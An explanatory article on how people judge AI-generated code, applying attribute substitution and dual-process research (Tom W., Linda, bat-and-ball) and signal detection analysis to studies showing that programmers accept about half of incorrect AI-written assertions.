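# Mental shortcuts in human evaluation of AI-generated code and other outputs

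## What does it mean to answer an easier question than the one asked?

AI systems write code, reports, summaries and analyses, and a person usually decides whether to use the result. For code, that decision depends mostly on whether the program does what it should for any input, and checking this properly takes time and skill. Psychologists who study judgement have argued since the 1970s that people who face a hard question often answer a similar but easier one, then treat that answer as if it settled the hard question. Psychologists call this attribute substitution. For example, a reviewer who sets out to learn whether code works may learn only that it reads well. The classic evidence for attribute substitution comes from puzzles and surveys unrelated to software, and how much it explains people's mistakes with AI output is still an open question.

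### A function that compares numbers

Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, discuss a small programming task that shows how such a swap could happen. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system that writes text and code.) The task is to take a list of numbers and a threshold, and to report whether any two numbers in the list are closer together than the threshold. Suppose a programmer asks an AI system for a function, meaning a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result, and gets this one, adapted from their example:

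```python
def has_close_elements(numbers, threshold):
    return any(abs(a - b) < threshold
               for a in numbers
               for b in numbers
               if a != b)
```

The code pairs each number *a* in the list with each number *b* in the same list, skips the pair if the two are equal, and returns "yes" if any remaining pair differs by less than the threshold.

The last line is meant to stop the function from comparing an entry with itself. Since *a* and *b* both run through the whole list, every entry gets paired with itself. The difference is then zero, so without the last line the function would return "yes" for almost every list. But the line compares values when it should compare positions, so the function also skips pairs of separate entries that hold the same number.

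The function correctly returns "yes" for the list [1.0, 2.8, 3.0] with a threshold of 0.3, because 2.8 and 3.0 differ by 0.2. It should also return "yes" for [1.0, 1.0] with a threshold of 0.5, because the two entries differ by zero, but it discards the only pair and returns "no".

The fault shows only when the list contains a repeated number and no two different numbers lie within the threshold. On [1.0, 1.0, 1.2] with a threshold of 0.5, the function returns the right result, but only because 1.0 and 1.2 are within the threshold. In Kaufman and Murali's original, the faulty comparison is in an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if some condition does not hold. Only 17.6 percent of the programmers who judged that assertion in their experiment recognised it as wrong.

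### What a reviewer might ask instead

Many software teams use code review, in which a second person reads new code before the team adopts it. The programmer submits a pull request, a proposal showing which lines the change would add or remove. A colleague comments on it and either approves it or sends it back. After approval, someone merges the change into the team's shared code. With AI tools, the programmer who asked for the code makes a similar judgement earlier, when deciding whether to keep it.

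The question that the reviewer should answer, the target question, is whether the function returns the right result for every list that someone might reasonably give it. Several easier questions lie close by:

- Is it tidy? The function is short, with sensible names and clean layout.
- Does it echo the description? The task mentions two numbers, a distance and a threshold, and all of them appear in the code, in roughly the order in which a person would say them.
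- Does it pass the example given? If the example is [1.0, 2.8, 3.0], yes.
- Does its author usually get things right? With a trusted colleague, the reviewer may know the answer before opening the file. With an AI system as the author, this question leads towards automation bias, the tendency to give an automated system's output too much weight and to look too little for contrary evidence.

A reviewer could answer all four without thinking about repeated numbers. A surface cue is a feature that people can judge without checking correctness. Tidiness is a typical one, and length and a confident tone are others.

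Working developers describe the same thing. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and watched 14 build an application with their own AI tools. One survey respondent merged a change after only skimming it because the model's explanation sounded so confident and included a neat summary of the unusual cases it supposedly covered. "The confident tone did the reviewing for me," the respondent wrote. The faulty code that developers reported typically looked right and worked in a quick demonstration, then broke somewhere the demonstration had not tested. In one case, an AI-written fix had silently turned off the checks on user input. These are developers' later accounts of their own mistakes, so they cannot establish how often a surface cue caused an approval. They do suggest that developers sometimes answer the easier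 questions listed above in practice.

### Attribute substitution and its three conditions

Kahneman and Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, named this process attribute substitution. By their definition, someone who has to assess one property of a thing (the target attribute) instead assesses a related property that comes to mind more readily (the heuristic attribute). In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) gives the example of a person who has to estimate what share of long-distance relationships end within a year. That person may instead judge how easily examples of quick break-ups come to mind. Kahneman writes that people who do this offer "a reasonable answer to a question that they have not been asked".

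Kahneman and Frederick expected people to substitute an easier question under three conditions. The account below follows Lee (2019), *An indirect debiasing method*, with the number-comparing function as the example.

1. The target property is relatively hard to reach. Nobody can see at a glance whether the function is right for every list.
2. A related property is easy to reach. Anyone who reads code regularly forms an impression of its neatness without trying.
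3. Reflection does not reject the swap. The reviewer could stop and think "tidy is not the same as correct", and does not. Kahneman assigns this monitoring to slow, deliberate thinking, or System 2, and regards it as lax most of the time.

Lee also tried to shift the conditions in three experiments. In the first, 84 business students chose between two trays of jelly beans, one with 1 red bean among 10 and one with 9 red beans among 100. Drawing a red bean earned a ticket for a $50 lottery. The target question is which tray offers the better odds, and the easier question is which tray holds more red beans. Forty-five percent of the students picked the second tray, the worse bet, compared with 24 percent of those who had first done a screen task in which words such as "probability" and "odds" flashed up for 20 milliseconds. The second experiment repeated that result and added a group who saw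 words such as "many" and "number" instead. Those words made no difference, as one would expect if everyone was already thinking about the number of red beans. The third experiment used a different problem, and the benefit disappeared when students had to hold a nine-digit number in memory, which presumably left them little capacity for reflection. The groups were small, and the first result was only just statistically significant (p = .039), so the experiments are more useful as an illustration of the three conditions than as proof of them.

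A reviewer can approve faulty code without any substitution in this sense, for example by understanding the question differently. In the code-review experiment of *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), researchers asked participants what seniority level was displayed for the author of a change. Only 48.1 percent of the responses matched the displayed level. The responses correlated at 0.41 with the participants' own ratings of the code's quality, while the displayed level correlated with those ratings at only 0.085. Participants had apparently reported how good the author seemed to be, which resembles substitution. But one developer in a pilot had deliberately reinterpreted the question, thinking it "too easy" and concluding that the researchers must want an opinion. In Kahneman's account, people who substitute know what the question is but don't notice that they have answered a different one.

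Reviewers can also skip the check knowingly. One developer told Latif and colleagues about accepting doubtful code because it had already cost money to generate, and planning to fix any faults later. The developer knew this was a risk. Other errors are plain slips. Someone who works patiently through the possible pairs but forgets about repeated numbers is still working on the target question.

A finding that people miss errors does not show whether a shortcut caused them to miss those errors. Even if one did, the finding would not show that AI output makes the shortcut more tempting or more harmful. Programmers were approving each other's neat but incorrect code long before AI wrote any, so a claim about AI needs a comparison with human work.

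### Why correctness is hard to judge

Kaufman and Murali count an assertion as correct if it never raises an error on an input and output that fit the function's description, and as incorrect otherwise. By the same standard, a function is correct only if it returns the right result on every permitted input, so proving it correct takes far more evidence than proving it incorrect. A thousand lists on which the number-comparing function returns the right result would not prove it correct, but a single counterexample, such as the list [1.0, 1.0] with a threshold of 0.5, proves it incorrect.

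Trying every input is rarely possible. Even with a fixed threshold and only lists of exactly five numbers, each between 0.0 and 99.9 with one decimal place, there are a million billion possible inputs (1,000 values for each number, or 1,000⁵ lists). A computer testing a million per second would need almost 32 years.

Programmers therefore test a selection of inputs. A unit test runs one small part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the programmer expects. The list [1.0, 2.8, 3.0] is a reasonable unit test, but the faulty function passes it. Choosing inputs at random would not help much. A random five-number list of the kind just described contains a repeated number about 1 percent of the time, and a batch of twenty has only an 18 percent chance of including a list with a repeat. So testers deliberately look for edge cases, which are unusual but permitted inputs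 on which code often fails. Examples include an empty list, a list with a single entry, and a list with repeated values such as [1.0, 1.0], which takes only a moment to test once somebody has thought of it.

In principle, reading has an advantage over testing because a careful reader can reason about every list at once, by asking which pairs the last line removes and whether it should remove all of them. Some programmers also write proofs that a computer can check. But a reader in a hurry may just imagine one ordinary list, follow it through the code and stop when the result comes out right, which is much closer to running a test.

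People also tend to avoid careful reading. The interview study plan *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (Määttä, Arif and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research to note that developers tend to shirk the work of understanding code when finishing the task comes first. It also lists checking methods from a study of programmers who used GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Some examined the code or ran it, some relied on automatic checks in their editor or looked things up in documentation, and some went by "pattern matching". Recognising a pattern is quick, and the faulty function has a very familiar one.

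Researchers who measure the quality of AI-generated code face the same limit. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026), a synthesis of empirical studies, reports that functional correctness is the outcome researchers have examined most often. In several of those studies, researchers judged correctness by running the code on test cases, including one study of Copilot's solutions to 2,033 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. "Correct" here means that the code passed the tests someone had chosen. The number-comparing function would count as correct in any such study whose tests left out the kind of repeated number it mishandles.

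### When a shortcut works and when it fails

Nobody can check every input, so every reviewer relies on shortcuts, and doing so is not in itself an error. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the article that began much of this research, Tversky and Kahneman described mental shortcuts as "quite useful" in general and compared them to judging distance by eye. Distant objects look blurred, so blur is decent evidence that something is far away. In poor visibility, though, near objects blur too, and people overestimate how far away they are. On very clear days, people underestimate distances. Anyone who knows the rule and the weather can predict these errors. Kahneman later added that observers can see that the day is hazy and could allow for it, but most of the time they don't.

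Kahneman also says in the 2003 version of *Maps of Bounded Rationality* that everyday intuitive judgements are normally skilled and reasonably successful. Tidiness may well be a sound cue to correct code in many teams, because a programmer who takes trouble over names and layout might also take trouble over repeated numbers. To the extent that this is so, a reviewer who favours tidy code will favour correct code. But if a tool produces equally tidy code whether or not the logic is sound, tidiness no longer helps the reviewer tell good changes from bad ones.

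Relying on an author's reputation creates a different problem. Suppose an author's changes are correct 95 times in 100, and a reviewer approves all of them because of that record. The reviewer is right 95 percent of the time with almost no effort, but lets through all five faulty changes. An accuracy score doesn't show this. A more informative measure is the false acceptance rate (some papers call it the false positive rate), which is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judge to be correct. This reviewer's rate is 100 percent. A colleague who caught three of the five would have a rate of 40 percent, even if the extra care also led to a few needless objections to good code and lowered their overall accuracy.

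How much a given rate matters depends on what the code does. Five faults in a script that someone runs once and deletes may not be worth the hours it would take to find them. The developers Latif and colleagues studied seem to have reasoned this way. They gave much of their routine programming to AI tools, but several kept login systems and database design for themselves because a mistake there would be too serious.

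## Do people really swap questions, and does the two-systems account explain it?

Attribute substitution is a claim about mental processes that nobody can observe directly. An approval of the faulty number-comparing function looks the same whether the reviewer judged only its neatness or tried to judge its correctness and made a mistake. Psychologists have therefore looked for indirect signs of a swap, mostly in puzzles about imaginary people and the price of a ball. The evidence that people swap questions is fairly good, but it is weaker for two claims that often accompany the idea: that people don't notice the swap, and that a division of thinking into two systems explains it.

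### Fast and slow thinking

The usual explanation is a dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two kinds. Kahneman calls them System 1 and System 2, labels he took from the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West. System 1 is fast, automatic and effortless, as when someone hesitates to eat chocolate shaped like a cockroach. System 2 is slow and deliberate, and people use it to multiply 17 by 258 or fill in a tax form.

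System 1 automatically produces impressions of size and distance, as well as more abstract ones, such as how similar two things are, whether something is good or bad, and how easily it comes to mind. When a question takes effort to answer, one of these impressions can stand in for the answer. In Kahneman's account, System 2 must endorse an impression before it becomes a judgement, but it can do so passively.

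Kahneman regards effort as the best sign of which system is at work, because two effortful tasks disrupt each other, as happened when Lee's students had to remember a long number. Time pressure and a good mood also weaken checking. Kahneman describes "System 2 monitors the activities of System 1" as shorthand for a prediction about what happens when something interrupts effortful thought, since the systems are not separate agents in the head.

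### Tom W., Linda and the two-group test

If people answer a hard question by answering an easier one instead, a group asked the hard question should give about the same answers as a separate group asked the easier one. Kahneman and Frederick named this test the heuristic elicitation design, decades after its best-known example.

Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, made up a graduate student called Tom W., who is intelligent, orderly and rather dull, likes corny puns, and has little feeling for other people. They asked 65 people to rank nine fields of study by how similar Tom was to a typical student in each. Another 114 people, all graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. A third group of 69 never saw the description and estimated what share of all graduate students each field had. These are the averages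 for five of the nine fields, with 1 as the top rank:

| Field | Estimated share of students | Similarity rank | Likelihood rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |

Across the nine fields, likelihood and similarity correlated at 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. Likelihood and the estimated size of the field correlated at −0.65, so people tended to rate smaller fields as more likely. More than 95 percent rated computer science as more likely than humanities and education, which was estimated to have about three times as many students.

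That ranking would make sense if the description were excellent evidence, but the psychology students had reason to think it was poor. They knew that a psychologist had based it on projective tests, in which people respond to ambiguous material such as inkblots, while Tom was still at school. Their median estimate was that predictions of someone's field from such tests would be right 23 percent of the time. They could have given more weight to the sizes of the fields, as people do when they have nothing else to go on. In a follow-up, participants who learned only that someone called Don was a graduate student gave rankings that correlated with field size at 0.74.

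The error in the Linda problem is logical. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about discrimination as a student. Participants ranked the probability of eight statements about her present life, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement cannot be more probable than the first.

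Of 88 undergraduates who ranked the statements by how well Linda fitted them, 85 percent put "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller", which is reasonable for a judgement of resemblance. Among people who ranked the same statements by probability, 85 to 90 percent gave the same order, including doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability. The average rankings for resemblance and probability correlated at 0.98.

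Misunderstanding can't explain most of these results. Participants who took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist would have made no error, so Tversky and Kahneman had 119 people rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, a format in which it is natural for one category to include another. Eighty-two percent still gave the feminist bank teller the higher rating. In a medical version, physicians ranked a patient's possible symptoms, and in an average of 91 percent of cases they ranked a pair of symptoms above the less typical symptom in the pair. When 62 of them were asked what they had taken each item to mean, 60 chose the reading under which this ranking is an error. Misunderstanding may still explain a few results. One participant in the Linda studies accepted the rule afterwards and said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion", much like the developer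 who reinterpreted the question about an author's seniority.

The two-group test compares averages, so it can't show how many individuals swapped questions. The two groups' answers may also agree because both relied on the same information, and anyone who knew only Tom's personality would have to use it for both questions. The Tom W. result is persuasive because people ignored other information they had that suggested a different answer. A similar test with code would need the same kind of conflict, so the sample would have to include plenty of tidy functions that fail and messy ones that work. Otherwise, one group's tidiness ratings might match another group's correctness ratings just because the tidy functions were mostly correct.

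A better way to test for a cause is to change how readily the easier answer comes to mind. Kahneman describes a survey by Fritz Strack and colleagues that asked college students how happy they were with life and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but correlated at 0.66 when the dating question did. Students who had just thought about their love lives apparently used those feelings to answer the broader question.

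### The bat-and-ball problem

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. What does the ball cost?

Almost everybody thinks of 10 cents first. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1, and the sum works out like this:

*x* + (*x* + 1) = 1.10
2*x* = 0.10
*x* = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. Shane Frederick, Kahneman's co-author, gave the problem to students, and 47 of 93 at Princeton and 164 of 293 at Michigan got it wrong. A single addition would have exposed the mistake, so Kahneman concluded that these students had not checked their answers.

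The suspected swap is that people drop the words "more than" and solve an easier problem, in which the bat costs a dollar and the correct answer is ten cents. This stretches the original definition a little, because people replace one sum with another rather than using one property to judge another. But the swap is easy to recognise because it leads to one particular wrong answer.

De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013), in *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity*, used the bat-and-ball problem to test whether people notice when they swap questions. They wrote a control version with nothing to swap, in which a magazine and a banana together cost $2.90, the magazine costs $2, and the question is how much the banana costs. Each of 248 students solved both versions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 percent. Only 21 percent solved the standard version correctly, while 98 percent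 solved the control. Of the wrong answers to the standard version, 99.5 percent were 10 cents, so people were not guessing at random.

Students who answered 10 cents were less confident about the ball than about the banana, and the difference was far too large to put down to chance (p < .0001). This suggests they had some idea that something was wrong.

In *Substitution Sensitivity and the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, Machalani, Gallant and colleagues (2020) repeated the study with 264 students at McGill University in Canada, using a pencil and an eraser in place of the bat and ball. Confidence fell again among those who gave the 10-cent answer. But far more students solved the standard version this time (50.4 percent), while 43.9 percent gave the answer that the swap predicts. On the control, 97.7 percent were right. The researchers suggest that some students had met this type of question before,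 for instance while preparing for a graduate admissions test.

The drop in confidence is hard to reconcile with Kahneman's claim that people do not notice the swap. But these students still handed in the wrong answer, and the results fit a weaker version of the claim, in which people sense that something is wrong with their answer but do not identify the swap.

Lower confidence on the standard version may not even show that people sense a problem with their answer. Machalani and colleagues point out that it might instead reflect the awkward wording of "more than" or doubts about one's arithmetic. Students who solved the standard version were about equally confident on both versions, which counts against the wording explanation, though these may be the students who found the wording easy. Problems without this kind of arithmetic produce a similar pattern. In *Biased but in Doubt* (2011), participants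 solved 20 percent of problems in which a stereotype and the group sizes suggested different answers, and 95 percent of those in which they suggested the same answer. Their confidence was about 10 percent lower when the two conflicted.

A little doubt may not help much, though. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* (2023) found that people's confidence was a poorer guide to which of their answers were right on tricky problems than on matched versions with no tempting wrong answer. A reviewer may likewise feel slightly less sure about a faulty function than about a sound one and still approve both.

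### When the first answer is right

In the textbook account, fast thinking produces the 10-cent answer, and people who say 5 cents have stopped to correct it. Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, tested this in seven studies by asking for two answers to the bat-and-ball problem. Participants gave the first answer under time pressure while doing another task that took up their attention, so they had little chance to deliberate. They could then think for as long as they liked before giving the second. Many who answered correctly the second time had already been correct the first time. Bago and De Neys conclude that these people used deliberation to verify a correct hunch.

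The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that in the pair's work on logic problems, people were right straight away about 30 percent of the time and corrected a wrong first answer through slow thinking about 10 percent of the time. By those figures, only about one correct answer in four came from a correction.

Some of these hunches may come from practice, as in Kahneman's examples of chess masters and of nurses who spot the early signs of heart failure. But repetition doesn't reliably produce the skill. When Raoelison, Janssen and De Neys (2019) gave people a series of bat-and-ball problems in *Repeated practice and feedback have minimal impact on the bat-and-ball problem*, most kept making the same error, though some learned to get the answer right, seemingly by intuition.

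De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, used findings like these to make a general criticism of exclusivity, his term for the assumption that certain answers are available only through deliberation. Dual-process theorists had evidence for this assumption. People who gave the supposedly deliberate answer tended to take longer and score higher on tests of cognitive ability, and time pressure often made that answer less common. According to De Neys, later studies and large replications have often found small effects or none.

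Not everyone accepts his alternative. Low, Butterfill and Michael (2023), in *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking*, argue that research on how people work out what others are thinking offers abundant evidence for exclusivity. Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, makes the more basic objection that puzzles such as the bat and ball set two thought processes against each other, and that watching one interfere with the other reveals little about what either can do alone.

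Psychologists also disagree about whether the quick correct answers involve logic. *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* (2025) supports the view that fast thinking has access to a problem's logical structure. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* (2025) sets out the rival view that people may be responding to a simpler feature that coincides with the logical answer. If so, some of these correct answers also come from swapping in an easier question that happens to have the same answer.

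In code review, a quick judgment is therefore a poor sign that the reviewer took a shortcut. An experienced programmer may see at once that the number-comparing function mishandles repeated values, while a novice may study it for ten minutes and miss the bug.

### Are there really two systems?

Other critics doubt that the two systems exist. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that the theory requires each system's features to occur together, so that a fast process is also automatic, effortless and outside awareness, and that nobody had shown this to be true. David Melnikoff and John Bargh made a similar case in 2018. A practised typist is fast and barely aware of individual keystrokes, but intends to type and can stop at will, so typing has features of both systems. If the features vary independently, there are many kinds of thinking and no good reason to sort them into two.

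Kahneman partly allows for this in his writing. He treats the ease with which thoughts come to mind as a continuum, and when he says that one system monitors the other, he is committed only to a prediction about what happens when effort is disrupted. But the more he relies on this defence, the less the two systems explain, because "System 1 did it" then means little more than "the answer came quickly and without effort".

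The definition of attribute substitution doesn't involve two systems, and the Tom W. and Linda results would stand even if psychologists abandoned the two-systems account. The account matters more for predicting which remedies will work. If System 2 catches errors whenever people take time to think, slowing them down should help in general. But if deliberation often just confirms the first answer, reviewers may need a prompt about the specific thing they missed.

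The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects on different grounds, arguing that simple rules can work very well in the right environment, even when they ignore most of the available information. For example, someone who has heard of only one of two foreign cities can guess that it is the larger, and will usually be right. His argument challenges the view that shortcuts are defects more than the claim that people use them.

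Gigerenzer also pointed out in 1991 that experimenters can make many of the classic errors disappear by changing how they present a problem. Kahneman replies that he would expect this, because people will overrule an intuitive answer if a rule they accept comes to mind early enough. For example, people apply statistical rules more readily to games of chance than to personalities, and they take more notice of group sizes when researchers tell them to think like statisticians. He says the reply isn't circular, because psychologists know a good deal about what brings such rules to mind. This defence works only if researchers say in advance when the error should appear. Otherwise they can attribute any error to a swapped question and any correct answer to a rule that came to mind in time, and no result could prove them wrong.

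### A checklist for telling substitution from its rivals

Suppose reviewers approve a tidy function that fails on repeated values. They may have judged tidiness in place of correctness. They may also lack the skill to find the fault, have decided that checking wasn't worth the effort, or have relied on an author who is usually right. These explanations predict somewhat different results:

| Explanation | Polish the code without changing what it does | Confidence in a wrong approval | Time spent | Pay for accuracy |
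|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Approvals rise | Fairly high, perhaps with some doubt | Often short | Little change, unless it brings the missed question to mind |
| Lack of skill | Little change, unless people guess from appearance | Low if people know their limits | Short or long | Little change |
| Deliberate economy of effort | Approvals may rise | Modest, since people know they did not check | Short | Clear improvement |
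| Reasonable trust in a source | Little change | Close to the source's track record | Short | More checking if the reward covers the effort |

Researchers can start by writing two versions of a faulty function that differ only in names, layout and comments, and two versions of a sound one that differ in the same way. If polish raises approval of the faulty function, something other than correctness is influencing reviewers. That does not yet establish substitution, because a reviewer who is short of time may knowingly judge by tidiness.

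**The next step is to check whether people have the skill.** Asking what the function returns for [1.0, 1.0] would show whether a reviewer can find the fault once somebody points to the right input. Tversky and Kahneman found that training in statistics made no difference when the two critical statements about Linda sat in a list of eight. When people rated just those two, only 36 percent of graduate students with several statistics courses made the error, compared with 82 percent of untrained undergraduates. The graduate students who saw the full list presumably had the knowledge they needed but did not use it.

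**Confidence and time need a matched control.** High confidence alone proves little, because some people are confident about everything. It is more useful to compare a reviewer's confidence in a faulty function with their confidence in an equally polished correct one. Response times need the same comparison. Machalani and colleagues cite work in which people who got the bat-and-ball problem wrong still spent much longer on it than on the control, so a slow answer does not rule out a swap. Using more than one measure also helps. *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks* (2023) notes that earlier studies found inconsistent signs of doubt when the group sizes were less lopsided, and it combines response time, confidence and the time people take to state their confidence.

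People who are saving effort on purpose should try harder when accuracy is rewarded. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, students could win $25 by betting on a sequence of colours from repeated rolls of a die. One option was the same as another but with an extra roll added at the front, so it could not be more likely to appear, but it looked more typical of the die. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 percent chose it. Betting did reduce errors in a problem about a woman named Linda. When people chose the more probable of two statements about her, 85 percent were wrong, compared with 56 percent when they chose which statement to bet on for an imaginary $10 prize. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that thinking about a bet draws attention to the cases in which one option pays and the other does not. If so, the bet helped by bringing the right question to mind, and a reminder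 about repeated values might help a reviewer as much as a bonus would.

Researchers can test whether reviewers approve code because they trust its source by changing the author's name and track record. Reviewers who trust a source for good reasons should approve its code less often when they learn that six of its last twenty changes were faulty. If this doesn't change their approval rate but a messier layout lowers it, trust in the source is probably not why they approved the code.

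## How well do people judge whether generated code is correct?

Programmers accepted about half of the incorrect AI-written assertions that Kaufman and Murali showed them. In other studies, business users and professional developers also missed serious faults, often while feeling confident in their work. These results are stronger evidence that people miss errors than that mental shortcuts, or AI itself, cause them to do so.

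### Half of the wrong assertions got through

Kaufman and Murali recruited 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professional developers. They used 26 functions from HumanEval, a set of small programming exercises OpenAI wrote to test code-writing models. For each function, they chose one correct and one incorrect assertion, which GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4 had written for an earlier project. Participants saw a function, a written description of what it does and one assertion about its result. They had to assume the function worked, decide whether the assertion described its behaviour accurately, and rate their confidence from 0 to 5.

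| Assertion | Participants accepted it | Participants rejected it | Average time to accept | Average time to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 73.9% | 26.1% | 103 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Incorrect | 51.0% | 49.0% | 97 seconds | 123 seconds |

The false acceptance rate was 51.0 percent. Average confidence was between 3.98 and 4.14 in all four situations, so it didn't indicate which answers were wrong. Programming experience, Python skill, practice writing assertions and use of AI tools didn't predict accuracy either.

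Participants did have some sense of the assertions' quality. They also rated how completely each assertion captured what the function does, and they rated correct assertions slightly higher than incorrect ones (2.66 against 2.35). Among the correct assertions, ratings correlated weakly (0.18) with the number of planted bugs the assertion could detect.

The largest gap came from a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1]. This is the incorrect assertion, with clearer names:

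```python
assert result == sorted([v for v in first
                         if v in second
                         and result.count(v) == 1])
```

The incorrect assertion keeps every value in the first list that is also in the second list and appears exactly once in the function's result. It then sorts these values and checks that they match the result. But the first list contains 1 twice, so the assertion keeps both copies, compares [1] with [1, 1] and raises an error, even though the function's result is correct. Ninety-two percent of the programmers who saw the correct assertion for this function recognised it as correct, but only 10 percent of those who saw the incorrect one recognised it as incorrect.

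The assertion probably fooled people because it seems to match the description, which asks for sorted, unique, common elements. It has a sorting step, a check against the second list and a count that must equal 1, which looks like a test for uniqueness. It also passes both examples in the function's description. One example contains a repeated number, but the repeat is in the second list, where it does not make the assertion fail.

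Participants judged one-line assertions about functions they could assume were correct. A reviewer of an ordinary change has more code to read and can assume less of it is correct. The models that wrote the assertions are also several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that alone does not make people better at spotting the ones that remain.

### Ability and leaning

The gap between 73.9 and 49.0 percent might partly reflect a tendency to call code correct. Signal detection theory can separate that tendency from the ability to distinguish correct code from incorrect code, and *The Vibe-Check Protocol* (2026) proposes using it to assess students who review AI-generated code.

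In this theory, each assertion gives the judge an impression of how sound it is. Correct assertions seem sounder on average, but impressions vary, so the impressions of correct and incorrect assertions form two overlapping bell curves. In the simplest version, the curves are equally wide. The judge accepts any assertion that seems sounder than some cut-off.

Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how well the judge distinguishes correct from incorrect assertions. It is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that when *d′* is zero, the judge cannot tell the two kinds apart. The criterion, written *c*, measures the judge's leaning towards accepting or rejecting assertions, and is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. When *c* is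 negative, the judge accepts even some assertions that look more like a typical incorrect one than a typical correct one.

Both measures follow from the two acceptance rates. If *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the area below it, then:

*d′* = *z*(0.739) − *z*(0.510) = 0.640 − 0.025 ≈ 0.62

*c* = −½ [*z*(0.739) + *z*(0.510)] = −½ (0.640 + 0.025) ≈ −0.33

*The Vibe-Check Protocol* counts catching an error as a success, whereas this calculation counts accepting a correct assertion as a success. This difference reverses the sign of *c* but does not change *d′*.

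A sensitivity of 0.62 is low. The programmers would have needed about 2.56 to be right about 90 percent of the correct assertions and 90 percent of the incorrect ones. The negative criterion means that they leaned towards acceptance, but with the same sensitivity and no lean, their overall accuracy would have risen only from 61.5 to 62.1 percent. They would have accepted 38 percent of the incorrect assertions instead of 51 percent, but they would also have rejected 38 percent of the correct ones.

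Leaning towards acceptance can also be sensible. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best cut-off, which can be simplified to:

*β* = (share correct ÷ share incorrect) × (cost of a needless objection ÷ cost of a missed error)

A reviewer should object to an assertion only when their impression of it is at least *β* times as likely to come from an incorrect assertion as from a correct one. If 90 percent of assertions are correct and both mistakes are equally bad, *β* is 9, and a reviewer who is no better than the average participant at telling correct assertions from incorrect ones should accept nearly everything. If missing an error is nine times as bad as objecting needlessly, *β* is 1, and the reviewer should not lean toward either accepting or objecting. Participants in the experiment leaned slightly toward accepting, with a *β* of about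 1.2. This would be ideal for someone who expected 55 percent of the assertions to be correct and minded both mistakes equally. About half were actually correct, so by that standard participants were only slightly too trusting.

An average over 26 functions also hides large differences between them. Kaufman and Murali give acceptance rates for five functions, the three with the largest gaps between the correct and incorrect versions and the two with the smallest:

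| Function | Accepted the correct assertion | Accepted the incorrect assertion | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements that two lists share | 92% | 90% | 0.14 | −1.35 |
| Numbers closer than a threshold | 77% | 82% | −0.20 | −0.83 |
| Whether two strings of brackets can be joined so that they balance | 18% | 18% | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| Whether one of three whole numbers is the sum of the others | 82% | 25% | 1.61 | −0.13 |
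| Largest even number in a range | 61% | 40% | 0.54 | −0.01 |

Each assertion received only about 14 judgements, so these figures are rough. But on the first three functions, people could barely tell sound assertions from faulty ones, and on the function involving numbers closer than a threshold, they accepted the faulty assertion slightly more often. Kaufman and Murali suggest that developers may be biased towards accepting AI-generated assertions, but a general bias should raise acceptance on every function, and people leaned strongly towards rejection on the bracket function.

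### Five ways of checking an assertion

To learn how people reached their verdicts, Kaufman and Murali asked another ten developers to think aloud while judging assertions for these five functions. This produced 50 judgements. The researchers identified five strategies, which people often combined:

- **Comparing clauses.** The developer matches each part of the assertion with a part of the function or its description. One noticed that an assertion was "entirely missing the integer criterion".
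- **Walking through the logic.** The developer follows the data through the assertion and checks that it ends up where it should.
- **Trying an example that passes.** The developer picks an ordinary input and confirms that the assertion allows the result.
- **Trying an example that fails.** The developer works through an input on which the assertion gives the wrong verdict.
- **Intuition.** The developer decides that the assertion seems right or wrong without a systematic check.

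In 31 of the 50 cases, developers read the description or comment first, then read the code to confirm what they expected. They worked through a failing example in 18 of the 29 cases where they judged an assertion incorrect, but in 14 of those 18 they already suspected a fault and used the example to confirm it. They only occasionally looked for a failing example when an assertion seemed correct.

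Seven of the 12 judgements that involved intuition were wrong, compared with four of the other 38. Intuition may have led people to wrong answers, but they may also have fallen back on it when they couldn't work out the answer. The overall error rate of 22 percent was lower than in the main experiment, perhaps because people reason more when they have to explain their thinking to a researcher.

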